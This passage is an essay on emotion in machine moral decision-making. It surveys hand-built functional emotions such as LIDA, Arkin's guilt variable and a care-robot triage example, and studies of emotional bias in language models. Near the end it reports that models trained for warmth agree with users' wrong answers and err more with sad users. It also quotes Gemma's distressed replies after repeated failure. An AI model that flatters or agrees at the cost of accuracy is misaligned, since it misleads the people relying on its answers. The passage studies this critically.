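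Ethical Systems' *The Case Against A.I. Controlling Our Moral Compass* reports a different objection from the philosopher Damon Horowitz, who thinks it undignified for people to use machines as ethical proxies out of convenience. His complaint is about the user. For example, a son who lets a program decide whether he should visit his dying mother has failed her in some way, even if the program tells him to go.

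### What "better" would mean

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object to the claim that machines would be better moral reasoners. Calling one reasoner better than another requires a standard, and they think this claim requires moral truths that people can know and that don't depend on what anyone wants. Philosophers dispute whether such truths exist. If a driverless car goes over a cliff, killing its passenger, to save five people in another car, there is no agreed answer by which to judge its choice. Consistency doesn't make a machine a better moral reasoner, because a machine with the wrong principle will make the wrong choice every time.

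The objection works against people who promise morally perfect robots, but it sets too high a standard for more modest claims. Arkin can measure his robots against the laws of war, which governments have already accepted, and Giubilini and Savulescu can measure their advisor against the user's own aims. Without some limits, though, their advisor would serve a psychopath as well as anyone else.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also doubt that people should hand over their moral decisions even to a better reasoner. Aristotle thought that a good life involves learning to act well through practice, and someone who always asks a machine gets little practice. The danger seems greater when a manager uses an app to decide whom to dismiss than when someone uses one to find the right recycling bin, because the manager may lose the ability to see when its recommendations are unfair. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins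 want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, to give researchers time to study such questions.

### Bias without emotion

A machine can also be unfair without feeling anything. Suppose 10% of the people released from prison in each of two districts steal again. The police catch half of these thieves in the first district, where they patrol heavily, and a quarter in the second. Their records will show that 5% reoffended in the first district and 2.5% in the second. Parole software that learns from these records will rate people from the first district as twice as risky, although they are no more likely to steal.

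Bias can come from a program's goal or rules as well as its data. A program designed to reduce a hospital's cost per patient may turn away frail people, who need longer stays. A council rule that gives housing priority to people who have lived in the area for ten years will disadvantage women who have just moved there to escape violent husbands. The officials who chose the goal and the rule may not have disliked either group. Language models also have biases, which researchers have begun to measure.

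Consistency can make such mistakes worse. One prejudiced magistrate affects only the people who come before him, and some of them may appeal to a fairer court. If every court uses the same program, an appeal may just produce the same answer. But a program's bias can be easier to find. An inspector can run a case twice, changing only the district, and compare the results, which she can't do with a magistrate who remembers the first hearing.

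### Why people object to machines making moral decisions

Most people don't want machines to make moral decisions. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, a 2018 paper by the psychologists Bigman and Gray, reports nine studies of Americans and Canadians. In several of them, participants read about a decision made by either a person or a machine, then rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that person or machine to make it.

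| Decision | Rating for a person | Rating for a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to release a prisoner on parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| A missile strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

In the surgery and missile studies, participants preferred the person to the machine although both made the same decision with the same result. Their ratings must therefore have reflected something about who was deciding, so the aversion to machines is not evidence that machines decide worse.

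Bigman and Gray think people rated the machine lower because it seemed to lack a mind. Participants thought machines less able to think than people and almost wholly unable to feel, and these beliefs statistically accounted for much of the difference in ratings. But the evidence about feeling is mixed. When the surgery succeeded, only the belief about thinking, of these two, helped to account for the difference. In another study, the machine described its emotions in an expressive voice. People attributed somewhat more feeling to it, but their approval rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, which could be chance. Making a machine seem emotional may therefore do little to make it acceptable.

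People are more willing to let machines advise than decide. When Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about the surgery, 64 chose a doctor advised by a machine, 32 chose a doctor alone, and four chose the machine alone. But in four studies with 2,604 people, Myers and Everett found that people distrust machine advisers too (*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, 2025). Participants trusted human advisers more even when the advice was identical (Shryock, *People are skeptical of AI's role in moral decision-making, study finds*, 2025). They also distrusted advisers who gave utilitarian advice, and expected machines to give more of it.

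People's aversion to machines making moral decisions has exceptions. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines* describes research suggesting that people may find it more acceptable for a robot than for a human to disobey an order out of respect for a patient's autonomy. Bigman and Gray studied only life-and-death decisions and didn't test whether people object equally to machines making nonmoral decisions.

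Evidence of a machine's skill changes some people's minds if they can compare it with a human. When Bigman and Gray offered a choice between a doctor and a machine whose decisions each turned out well 75% of the time, 7% of people chose the machine. When the machine's rate was 95%, the share choosing it was 72%. But people who read about only the doctor or only the machine didn't rate that decision-maker as significantly more acceptable at 95% than at 75%, much as donors who see a single appeal tend to ignore the number of children.

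Even in the direct comparison, 28% chose the doctor despite the lower success rate. If the figures were accurate, their choice would lead to 20 more bad outcomes in every 100 cases. They might still have chosen the doctor for a reason, such as wanting someone who could explain the decision to the child's parents and take the blame. A hospital could provide this by making a doctor responsible for the machine's decisions.

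## Can a machine keep the useful functions of emotion without the interference?

A nurse's worry may send her back to check on a patient, but if it is too strong, she may misread the chart. Several researchers have tried to give machines a functional emotion that would prompt the check without interfering with the reading of the chart. A functional emotion is an internal state that serves some of the functions of human emotion, and the term doesn't imply that the machine feels anything. Most of this work predates large language models, so the designers had to plan each part by hand, and few of the designs got beyond simulation. In several designs the interference returned, because a signal strong enough to redirect the machine could also mislead it.

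### Feelings in LIDA

The most ambitious of these designs uses LIDA, a software model of human cognition developed by computer scientist Stan Franklin's group at the University of Memphis. LIDA grew out of IDA, a working program that found new postings for American sailors finishing a tour of duty. Wallach, Franklin and Allen (2010) explained how LIDA could make moral decisions in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*. Parts of LIDA were running by then, but others were only designs, and the paper's moral examples describe how a finished version should behave. In *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, Wallach (2007) had cautioned that it would be hard to know whether such a system could count as a moral agent without building one.

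LIDA follows a theory of consciousness by the neuropsychologist Bernard Baars, in which many specialised processes work at once and groups of them compete for attention. The winning group's information goes to all the other processes, which use it to select an action. Franklin's group thinks people repeat this cycle of sensing, attending and acting five to ten times a second.

Feelings are LIDA's only source of motivation. Each feeling is a node in a network that also has nodes for objects, categories and actions. A feeling node's valence is permanently positive or negative, so distress at running out of breath and relief at breathing again are separate nodes. The node's activation is a number that represents how strong the feeling is at that moment.

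Suppose a robot running LIDA is folding towels in a nursing home when it hears a cry. Experience has linked cries to a node for distress, so the cry activates that node. The distress adds activation to the nodes representing the cry, so the cry wins the competition for attention over the towels. The distress then adds activation to stored actions that suit the situation, such as going to the person who cried. It can also affect how the robot carries out the action, much as an angry person may squeeze a can of soda harder than usual.

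This would do much of what unease did for the teacher who saw her pupils laughing at a boy. But the same number affects both what the robot notices and what it does, so an error in that number distorts both. A robot that has learned to respond too strongly to cries will notice them too readily and abandon other tasks too readily. Wallach and colleagues also warn that negative feelings may attach automatically to people outside the agent's own group, which would give the machine a prejudice that nobody programmed.

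### Copying software

LIDA makes most of its choices in a single cycle, without deliberating. It usually starts deliberating when a situation seems new, because no learned response fits. Wallach and his co-authors give the example of an employee who has learned to use Photoshop at work and feels an urge to copy it onto his home computer.

A process that the designers call a proposer brings the idea of copying the program to his attention, which starts a timer. If the timer runs out, he will almost certainly copy it. But his memory links copying to stealing, so the idea retrieves the rule against stealing. Another process, an objector, brings that rule to his attention and stops the timer. A supporter may then restart the timer with the thought that he would use the program for his employer's work. The thought that he would also use the program for his own projects would stop the timer again.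 The deliberation ends when a proposal has gone long enough without an objection.

To keep the deliberation from going on forever, the designers make each proposer, supporter and objector lose some strength whenever it gets attention. They also make the timer slightly shorter after each restart. They planned another process to monitor the deliberation and end it if it ran too long, but hadn't implemented it.

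These measures would have helped EVR choose a restaurant, but they let the strength of an urge influence the result. Suppose the urge to copy the program starts at 10 and the objection at 6. Each loses a point whenever it gets attention, and anything below 3 can't get attention. After each has had attention four times, the urge is at 6 and the objection is at 2. The objection can't come up again, so the timer runs out and he copies the program, even though the argument against stealing is as good as it was at the start.

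Wallach and colleagues accept that strong proposals will eventually outlast weak objections, but they point out that a strong rule can also outlast a weak proposal, forcing the agent to look for an option that meets the objection. For instance, the employee might ask his company to buy a second licence. Whether he does so depends on how strongly he has learned the rule.

If the employee faces the temptation often, LIDA can form a node for the more specific rule against copying software without a licence. This node gains links to negative feelings, and in time it prevents the idea of copying from coming up. A conclusion he once reasoned his way to has become a cached value. That saves him a lot of thought, but it may also stop him from learning about exceptions. If a new licence allows a copy at home, he may never consider making one. In LIDA, an agent must deliberately choose to copy software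 at least once before it can learn to do so automatically. LIDA also learns by comparing the results of an action with its predictions, so if he never makes a copy, he gets no correction, much like the nurse who kept quiet.

### Alarms and strong feelings

LIDA also has alarms for emergencies. When a car cuts in front of a driver, she may brake and turn the wheel as she becomes aware of the danger. LIDA copies this by sending a learned danger signal straight to a stored action, skipping the usual competition for attention and the usual choice between actions. Wallach and his co-authors estimate that alarms in people take less than 50 milliseconds.

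That speed is useful on a motorway, but it leaves no time to check whether the response is appropriate. Suppose a care robot has a fall alarm that makes it grab the arm of anyone who stumbles. If a patient has just had shoulder surgery, the grab may do more damage than the fall would have done. The robot may have her medical notes in memory, but the alarm triggers the grab before the robot consults them.

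In LIDA, stronger affect increases learning up to a point, then reduces it. This resembles the pattern psychologists have proposed for human performance under stress. Franklin's group had a reason to include this pattern, since LIDA is meant to explain human cognition as well as to control machines. An engineer who only wants a good care robot could leave it out, and probably should unless it turns out to have some benefit.

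Other problems are harder to leave out of a machine. Wallach and colleagues admit that a LIDA agent, like a person, may be highly prone to act on strongly reinforced impulses without necessarily considering others' needs. They describe the model as morally neutral, able to support moral learning but with values that depend on what the agent learns. They also leave open whether a number with no bodily feeling behind it can do everything a feeling does in a decision.

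### Emotion added to a moral calculation

*Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do* (Pontier and Hoorn, 2012) presented a moral reasoner that had no emotions. The reasoner rated each action by how well the action served four goals, listed here in order of importance: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just. In simulations of six real medical cases, it reached the same conclusions as expert ethicists. The test was small, and some agreement was likely because the goals and their order came from a standard approach in medical ethics.

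Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues, in *Moral Coppélia*, then combined the reasoner with a model of emotion. The combined system prefers the action with the highest value of

S = w₁M + w₂U + w₃E

where M is how well the action serves the moral goals, U is how well it serves the agent's own goals, and E, between 0 and 1, is how close the agent's emotions are expected to come to their desired levels. The three weights set how much each term counts.

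Leaving out U for simplicity, pushing the man off the bridge might score 0.6 on M and 0.1 on E, while holding back scores 0.4 and 0.8. If M has a weight of 0.8 and E a weight of 0.2, pushing gets 0.50 and holding back gets 0.48, so the system pushes him. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, pushing gets 0.40 and holding back gets 0.56, so the system holds back. In their own simulations, Pontier and his co-authors used the emotional term to reproduce people's usual answers to the trolley and bridge cases.

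They also tested the model on data from 153 people, who estimated how likely they were to make a criminal choice in four scenarios. Participants rated how risky each crime seemed and how bad it would make them feel, and the researchers measured their honesty and humility. The researchers tuned the model on half of the sample and used it to predict the other half's choices. The full model predicted these better than versions that used only the moral, rational or emotional part.

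This is evidence that emotion helps explain what people do, including the crimes they would consider committing, but not that it would help a machine choose well. The emotional term concerns the agent's own feelings, so a care robot that gave it a large weight might put off telling a patient bad news because the conversation would lower E.

The emotion term, E, can never add more than its weight, which protects the system from a single overwhelming emotion. But the system has to calculate M, U and E for every action before it can compare the actions, so adding E slows the decision. Emotion still affects the verdict, but without the speed that makes emotional heuristics useful.

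### A robot with a guilt variable

Arkin's group designed emotion to act after a decision, not during it. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe two components for armed robots, which they tested only in simulation. The first, the ethical governor, checks a planned attack against the laws of war and the robot's orders. In one simulation, a drone's control program ordered it to fire on enemy soldiers at a funeral. The governor blocked the attack because the soldiers were in a cemetery, which it treated as a protected cultural site.

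The other component, the ethical adaptor, keeps a running total that represents guilt. After each attack, the robot compares the actual damage with the damage it had predicted. Guilt rises if the damage exceeds the prediction by more than a set margin, or if a human operator criticises the robot. The amount is

G = a(β − θ)

where β is a weighted sum of several kinds of harm, θ is a threshold for that robot, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that is lower for more important missions.

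In the group's example, an unmanned helicopter predicts no civilian harm and drops a bomb, which kills two civilians and badly damages a building. The following calculation leaves out the threshold.

| Kind of harm | Amount | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties on the robot's own side | 0 | Infinite | 0 |
| Civilian casualties | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Civilian casualties beyond the permitted level | 1 | 50 | 50 |
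| Damage to buildings beyond the permitted level | 1 | 25 | 25 |

The total is 77, and a is 0.75 for this mission, so guilt rises by 57.75. As guilt passes a series of thresholds, the robot loses access to its weapons, starting with the most destructive. At 100 it loses all of them until people have reviewed what happened, though it can still scout. A second attack like this one would bring guilt to 115.5. Arkin and colleagues chose all these numbers arbitrarily to show that the mechanism works, and don't recommend them for a real robot.

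The guilt variable avoids some of the problems with human guilt. It doesn't distract the robot from its next decision, and the robot can't lower it by making excuses. It can only remove options, so it can never give the robot a new reason to fire. If it is too high, the robot will be too cautious, which is usually better than using too much force.

But the adaptor responds mainly to surprise. If the robot had correctly predicted that a permitted attack would kill 20 civilians, its own assessment would add no guilt. In the example, the two deaths contribute only 2 of the 77 points, while a single casualty on the robot's own side would disable every weapon. The importance of the mission also reduces guilt for the same harm. If a were 0.1, the attack would have added only 7.7 points, so a commander who overstated a mission's importance could keep the robot armed. The adaptor may stop the robot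 from using the bomb again, but it doesn't correct the prediction that made the bomb seem safe.

The robot has no variable for compassion. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may consider this a serious omission, but reply that the laws of war already require much of what compassion would, such as protecting civilians and the wounded. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin hoped to add compassion, sympathy and remorse to robots that look after children and elderly people. The method of removing options would need to change for this work, because a robot barred from lifting people after dropping one could not pick up the next patient who fell.

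### Values based on the robot's body

In *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016) argue that a moral robot needs values of its own. They object that laws like Asimov's work only if a robot fully understands them and always perceives its situation correctly. Their robot would start with a simple "physiology" of internal variables and simulated hormones, which might include a battery level to maintain. It would then learn from experience and from the people around it, as a child does. If it later saw one person hit another and heard a cry of pain, it should react with something like anger or compassion and intervene. Researchers had already built simpler robots with some of the necessary parts, such as simulated arousal, but the moral robot was only a proposal.

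The proposal represents an emotional state with four numbers. Hope and fear are expectations of something good or bad. Frustration occurs when something good fails to happen, and relief when something bad fails to happen. The overall valence is

valence = hope + relief − fear − frustration

Arousal is a different weighted sum of the same four numbers. Suppose a robot is about to help a frail patient stand up, with a hope of 5 and a fear of 5, and all the weights for arousal are 1. Its valence is 0, which favours neither helping nor waiting, but its arousal of 10 indicates that the situation is important. Balkenius and his co-authors suggest that a robot could use arousal to decide how much attention to give something. Having a separate number for this is an advantage over LIDA, where one number affects both attention and the choice of action.

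The rest of the proposal is riskier. Balkenius and colleagues define shame as the expectation of social punishment and pride as the expectation of praise. A robot that learned these emotions in Huckleberry Finn's town would be ashamed of helping Jim. Basing values on the robot's own body could also give it something like self-interest. Part of Arkin's case for robots was that they needn't protect themselves, but a robot that has learned to fear an empty battery may leave a patient to recharge. Its designers could make its needs count for less than people's, but they would then rely on the kind of rule the proposal tries to avoid.

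### Scheutz's dilemma

Giving robots emotions may also be bad for the robots. In *The Affect Dilemma for Artificial Agents*, Scheutz considers a robot that helps an elderly woman out of bed. If it shows no reaction to her pain, she may think it doesn't care. If it displays sympathy without having any, she may become attached to a machine that can't return her feelings, which leaves her open to exploitation. If it has real emotions, it may suffer. Scheutz concludes there are moral reasons both for and against giving machines emotions.

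He thinks developing them is the lesser evil. People will keep expecting emotional reactions from machines that act like people, and he doubts anyone could stop researchers from building such machines. He compares the decision to having children, who can also suffer.

Scheutz also argues that emotions could help machines that lack the time or computing power to find the best answer. A quick assessment of how good or bad a situation is could interrupt what the machine is doing, direct its attention and let it settle for a good enough answer. Rules can be quick too, but Scheutz expects them to fail in situations their designers didn't foresee. He wants researchers to test the value of emotion by comparing emotional mechanisms with other methods on the same tasks.

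For these uses, a designer may need only a functional emotion. A number can interrupt a program, and nobody thinks Arkin's robot suffers when its guilt variable rises. The dilemma is therefore more serious for companion robots than for robots that only need to set priorities. Scheutz would probably see a limit to this conclusion, because he assumes that a machine built sufficiently like a human mind would have states like human ones.

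### A care robot with two patients

Even a robot that can't suffer may have its judgment distorted by a functional emotion. Suppose a robot is looking after two patients and can help only one at a time. It gives each a score:

score = estimated harm + alarm

Suppose a robot scores each patient by adding estimated harm and alarm, then helps the one with the higher score. Estimated harm is how badly the patient will be hurt if the robot doesn't help. Alarm is a quick reaction to signs such as shouting. Patient A is loud, with an estimated harm of 1. Patient B is quiet, with an estimated harm of 10 and an alarm of 2, for a score of 12. If A's alarm is 9, his score is 10 and the robot helps B. If A shouts louder and his alarm rises to 15, his score is 16 and the robot helps him instead, even though he hardly needs it.

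The designers could cap alarm at 8. A's score could then be no higher than 9, and the robot would help B however loudly A shouted. But suppose A is shouting because he can't breathe, and the robot has underestimated the harm to him, which is really 14. The robot should help A first, and it would have done so if the cap hadn't made it go to B.

Changing the cap can't solve this problem. The robot has the same estimates and the same alarms whether A is bored or choking, so any rule that uses only those numbers will pick the same patient both times and be wrong in one of the two cases. The designers can choose which mistake to risk or give the robot a way to find out more.

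If they have to choose, they need to know the chance, q, that an alarm of 15 means a real emergency. Leaving A without help does 14 units of harm if the emergency is real and 1 if it isn't, or 1 + 13q on average. Leaving B does 10. The robot should therefore go to A only if q is more than 9/13, or about 69%. A hospital could estimate q from its records. If only a third of such alarms were real emergencies, the cap would be a good idea, even though it would sometimes lead the robot to leave a choking patient without help.

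### Four remedies and their costs

Besides capping alarm, designers could let it decay, use it only to direct attention, or add a process that arbitrates between alarm and a fuller assessment. In the table, A's alarm starts at 15 in every row, and under decay, alarm halves every minute. A check takes 30 seconds and reveals the true harm to A. The arbitration process triggers a check when the alarm for a patient exceeds the estimated harm by more than 10.

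| Remedy | Patient helped if harm to A is really 1 | Patient helped if harm to A is really 14 |
|---|---|---|
| None | A (wrong) | A (right) |
| Cap of 8 | B (right) | B (wrong) |
| Decay, after one minute without new shouting | B (right) | B (wrong) |
| Attention only | B, after a check (right) | A, after a check (right) |
| Arbitration | B, after a check (right) | A, after a check (right) |

A cap is the simplest remedy and takes no time. It works best when false alarms are common and the robot can't check whether an alarm is real. However, the robot can't distinguish a worrying noise from a desperate one if both exceed the cap.

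Decay helps if a brief noise caused the alarm. After a minute, A's alarm has fallen to 7.5 and B's to 1, so B wins 11 to 8.5. LIDA uses a similar method to stop the same thoughts from taking up attention indefinitely. But if A is bored and keeps shouting, his alarm will stay high. If he is choking, he'll soon be unable to shout, and his alarm will fade just as his need becomes greatest. Arkin's guilt variable avoids this problem because it never falls during a mission, but a care robot whose alarm never fell would keep responding to the morning's noises all day.

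When alarm only directs attention, it determines which patient the robot checks first but adds nothing to anyone's score. The robot looks at A, revises its estimate of the harm to him, and compares the new figure with 10. This keeps the most useful part of the alarm, the warning that the estimate may be wrong. But B has to wait 30 seconds, or three minutes if there are six loud patients, and the check may itself be mistaken.

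Directing attention can also cause harm. A robot that kept returning to the loudest patient would resemble the flooded manager who couldn't read past the first page, even if its scores were fair. The designers would need to limit how often an alarm could interrupt it. For example, after checking A, the robot could ignore further shouting from him for a few minutes unless his breathing or pulse changed.

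Arbitration can avoid some of those checks. When A's alarm is only 9, it exceeds the estimated harm by 8, so the robot uses the ordinary scores and goes straight to B. But if A is really choking and can only cry weakly, the robot will make the wrong choice without checking. The designers could lower the limit from 10 to 5, but the robot would then check many more patients who turned out to be fine. And if the arbitrator uses alarm to estimate how much time is left, a loud patient can cause it to skip the check that would have exposed a false alarm.

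*Kantian one day, Consequentialist the next* proposes giving emotion the opposite role. The planned robot would consult utilitarianism, Kant's theory and the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of duties, which can outweigh one another in particular cases. When these frameworks conflicted, simulated moral emotions such as guilt, anger and compassion would help it decide. Suppose the care robot had promised to come whenever A called. If Kant's theory required it to keep that promise but utilitarianism required it to help B, its simulated emotions would help it choose between them.

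This would let the robot act without first settling which moral theory is correct, and it may be close to what people do. But it gives emotion the most influence where mistakes are hardest to detect. If the robot's guilt level were still high from dropping a different patient that morning, that incidental emotion could decide between A and B. The researchers planned to compare the robot's choices with people's, which would show whether they matched, but not whether either were good.

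The best arrangement for the care robot is probably to let alarm trigger a quick check, limit repeated interruptions, and use a cap only when there is no time to look. But a third patient, C, may be having a stroke in silence, with an estimated harm of 1 and an alarm of 0. None of the four remedies would send the robot to her, because they all depend on an alarm, so it also needs to make regular rounds of patients who seem fine.

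## Does emotion distort the moral judgments of language models?

Language models pick up emotional patterns from human writing without anyone choosing to include them, whereas designers of hand-built robots decide whether to add an alarm signal or a guilt variable. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of mostly human text. An angry customer writes a different letter from a satisfied one, so a model will predict both letters better if it represents anger in some way. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), published by Anthropic, gives this explanation of why the company's Claude models have such representations. In post-training, the next stage, developers train the model to play a helpful assistant, but they can't specify how the assistant should act in every situation. In situations they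 haven't covered, the model may draw on human patterns of reaction.

Post-training often rewards answers that people approve of, and people may approve of sympathy and agreement as well as accuracy. So the old argument that a computer has no fear or greed unless someone programs them in doesn't apply to language models.

Three claims about emotion in language models are easy to confuse: that a model's text sounds emotional, as when it apologises profusely for getting a sum wrong; that an internal state resembling an emotion steers what the model does; and that the model feels something. A model could write the apology without any such state, or have the state without feeling anything.

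### Adding emotion to moral scenarios

In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added emotions to short descriptions of what someone had done and asked seven models how acceptable the action was. They took 4,678 everyday situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing cases that people tend to disagree about. In one case, someone bought a purebred puppy from a reputable breeder instead of adopting from a shelter.

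For each situation, GPT-5.1 chose one positive and one negative emotion from a list of 12 and wrote a version with each. The puppy buyer was "feeling joy" in one version and "feeling remorse" in the other, with no reason given for either emotion. The models rated the original and both new versions from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

Saim and Jiang also used 1,008 claims about what someone deserves or may expect, in groups of four that differ by only a few words. For example, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it is your anniversary or birthday, but not because his brother has died or because you cheated on him. All four claims in a group received the same pair of emotions.

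This design lets Saim and Jiang count reversals. Suppose a model gives the two reasonable claims in a group an average rating of 5.5 and the two unreasonable ones 3.0. If adding anger changes the averages to 4.0 and 4.5, the model now rates the unreasonable claims as more acceptable, so the group counts as reversed. The table shows the average change in rating for the everyday situations and the share of groups that were reversed for the claims about what people deserve.

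| Model | Change with positive emotion | Change with negative emotion | Reversals with positive emotion | Reversals with negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% | 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% | 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% | 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% | 7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% | 4% |
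| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% | 3% |

Positive emotions mostly raised the ratings and negative emotions mostly lowered them. Saim and Jiang report reversals in "up to 20%" of cases, but that figure comes from one small model's results for negative emotions. That is roughly 50 reversals in about 250 groups, compared with eight to ten for GPT-5.1.

Saim and Jiang conclude that more capable models are less susceptible. The two smallest models changed most, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash changed least. But Qwen-3-30B, which has 30 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training), reversed fewer groups than Llama-3.3-70B, which has 70 billion, so size can't be the whole explanation.

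Large changes in opposite directions can also average out to nearly zero. Negative emotions raised Qwen-3-30B's ratings by only 0.15 points on average, but the changes had a standard deviation of 1.75 points. The standard deviation for GPT-5.1 was 0.79, so its individual ratings were steadier too.

Some emotions had the opposite effect from what their valence suggests. Remorse is unpleasant, but it raised most models' ratings of how acceptable actions were, while relief often lowered them. When Saim and Jiang left out these two emotions, negative emotions lowered the average rating in all seven models.

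### Whether the added emotion was relevant

Saim and Jiang meant to add incidental emotions, ones that weren't directly tied to the action and so shouldn't have changed the verdict. But one of their sentence patterns begins "Out of", which gives a motive. A parent who cuts a teenage daughter off from the internet out of anger seems to be punishing her, while one who does it out of fear may be trying to protect her. A careful human judge might well rate the two cases differently.

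Remorse is also evidence about the person. Someone who feels remorse has probably recognised a problem with what she did, and may be less likely to do it again. That is a good reason to blame her less, though it can't make the act any better. A single rating of acceptability doesn't separate judgments of the person from judgments of the act, so the result for remorse may be less paradoxical than it looks.

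The claims about what people deserve are better evidence of distortion, because a birthday is as good a reason for dinner whether the person expecting it is joyful or disgusted. An emotion can still matter to one claim in a group and not to another. Remorse, for example, seems more relevant to cheating on a boyfriend than to having a birthday. That difference could reasonably narrow the gap between the claims, but it is hard to see how it could justify reversing their order.

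The instructions may have exaggerated the effect. Each model saw all three versions of a situation in the same prompt, which asked it to consider how much adding emotion changed the acceptability. That request might have led a model to rate the versions differently when it wouldn't have done so seeing each one alone. Saim and Jiang also compared the emotional versions only with the original. Adding a neutral phrase such as "On a Tuesday" would have shown how many ratings change with any rewording.

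The experiment also tests how models respond to emotions in a story. It doesn't test whether an emotional state of their own biases them, the way a juror's anger might bias a verdict.

### The human comparison

Four people rated 100 of the everyday situations in all three versions. Their average rating was 3.82 for the originals, 4.02 with positive emotions and 4.07 with negative ones. Negative emotions made the actions slightly more acceptable to people, and only one of the four showed the pattern typical of the models. Saim and Jiang take this as evidence of a gap between models and human values.

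Four raters are too few to show how people in general respond. With negative emotions, one rater's average fell by 0.26 and another's rose by 0.85. All four rated actions with remorse as more acceptable, as most of the models did, which suggests that the models may have learned this response from people.

The size of the gap also depends on the model. Qwen-3-8B's judgments shifted by more than a point in each direction, far more than the raters' averages of 0.20 and 0.25. GPT-5.1's shifted by 0.12 and 0.24, about as much as the raters' did, although in the opposite direction from theirs for negative emotions. The comparison gives some reason to think that the smallest models are more easily swayed than people, but no reason to think that GPT-5.1 is.

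### Sympathy for victims

Models may also share people's tendency to judge victims more favorably. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, a 2026 paper, measured how much higher models rated a person's moral character when they were the victim of a minor harm. On a nine-point scale, the increase ranged from 0.5 for DeepSeek V3.1, which was close to the human result, to 1.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4 and ChatGPT 5 Thinking were in between, at 0.7 and 1.4.

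This is a different bias from the identifiable victim effect. Having your bicycle stolen doesn't make you more honest, so a judge who relied on such a model might trust a victim's evidence too readily. But the ratings don't show whether anything like sympathy produced the increase. The models may instead have learned that people write more kindly about victims.

Language models can also show human biases that need not involve emotion. Cheung and colleagues (2025), cited in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026), argued that language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making. The best-known candidate is omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful act more severely than an equally harmful failure to act. People can have this bias because acting feels worse or because they follow a rule against causing harm, and a model could learn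 either pattern from their writing.

### Training for warmth

Developers can train a model to sound more emotional, and this seems to affect more than its style. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, collected 1,617 real conversations and rewrote the models' replies to be warmer while keeping their content the same. They trained five models (Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o) on the rewritten conversations, then gave the original and warm versions questions with checkable answers.

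The warm versions made more mistakes on every kind of question. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points for medical questions, 8.4 for questions about common falsehoods, 5.2 for conspiracy theories and 4.9 for trivia. The paper's summary gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but the average increase in its results is 7.4 points.

The warm models' error rate was 6.8 percentage points higher than the originals' when the user made no personal remarks, and 11.9 points higher when the user expressed sadness. Anger and happiness did not significantly change the gap. The gap was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

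To check whether any extra training would have done the same damage, Ibrahim and her colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. With one exception, the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

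The experiment used factual questions, so it doesn't measure moral judgment directly. But an adviser who gets the facts wrong will often give bad moral advice, and misleading a sad person about her medicine is itself a moral failure. One plausible explanation is that kindness and agreement often go together in human writing, because people soften the truth to protect their relationships. A model that learns to sound kind may also learn to agree, without having any state that resembles sympathy.

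### Distress after repeated failure

A model can also sound distressed without anyone intending it. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models tasks and repeatedly told them their answers were wrong. Many of the tasks were number puzzles with no solution. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored each reply for frustration from 0 to 10.

The average negative emotion score of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, had risen from 1.5 to 5.5 by the eighth attempt. More than 70% of its eight-turn conversations contained strong negative emotion (a score of 5 or more), compared with less than 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. In one reply Gemma wrote, "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem." Other replies broke down into capital letters and sad faces.

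Two of the three researchers worked at Anthropic, which also made the scoring model and one of the calm models, and this is a reason for some caution. However, when GPT-5-mini rescored 260 replies, its scores were within a point of the originals for 78% of them.

Pretraining doesn't seem to explain the difference between models. Soligo and colleagues compared Gemma with two other open models, Qwen and OLMo, before and after post-training. Before post-training, all three were about equally likely to continue a reply with emotional language. Afterward, Gemma was more likely to do so and the other two were less likely. Models may learn the pattern from human writing, but developers have a good deal of influence over how often it appears.

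The researchers then tried to remove the distress. Reassuring Gemma in the prompt helped, but about a tenth of its replies still showed strong frustration. Training it on calm replies alone didn't work. Direct preference optimisation, a method that shows a model two replies to the same question and trains it to favour one, was more successful. Training on just 280 pairs of frustrated and calm replies cut the share of highly frustrated replies from 35% to 0.3%, without lowering Gemma's scores on tests of mathematics, science or reasoning.

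This made Gemma less likely to become distressed, but it didn't make Gemma good at recovering. When the researchers gave it the start of an extremely frustrated reply, 38% of its continuations were still highly frustrated.

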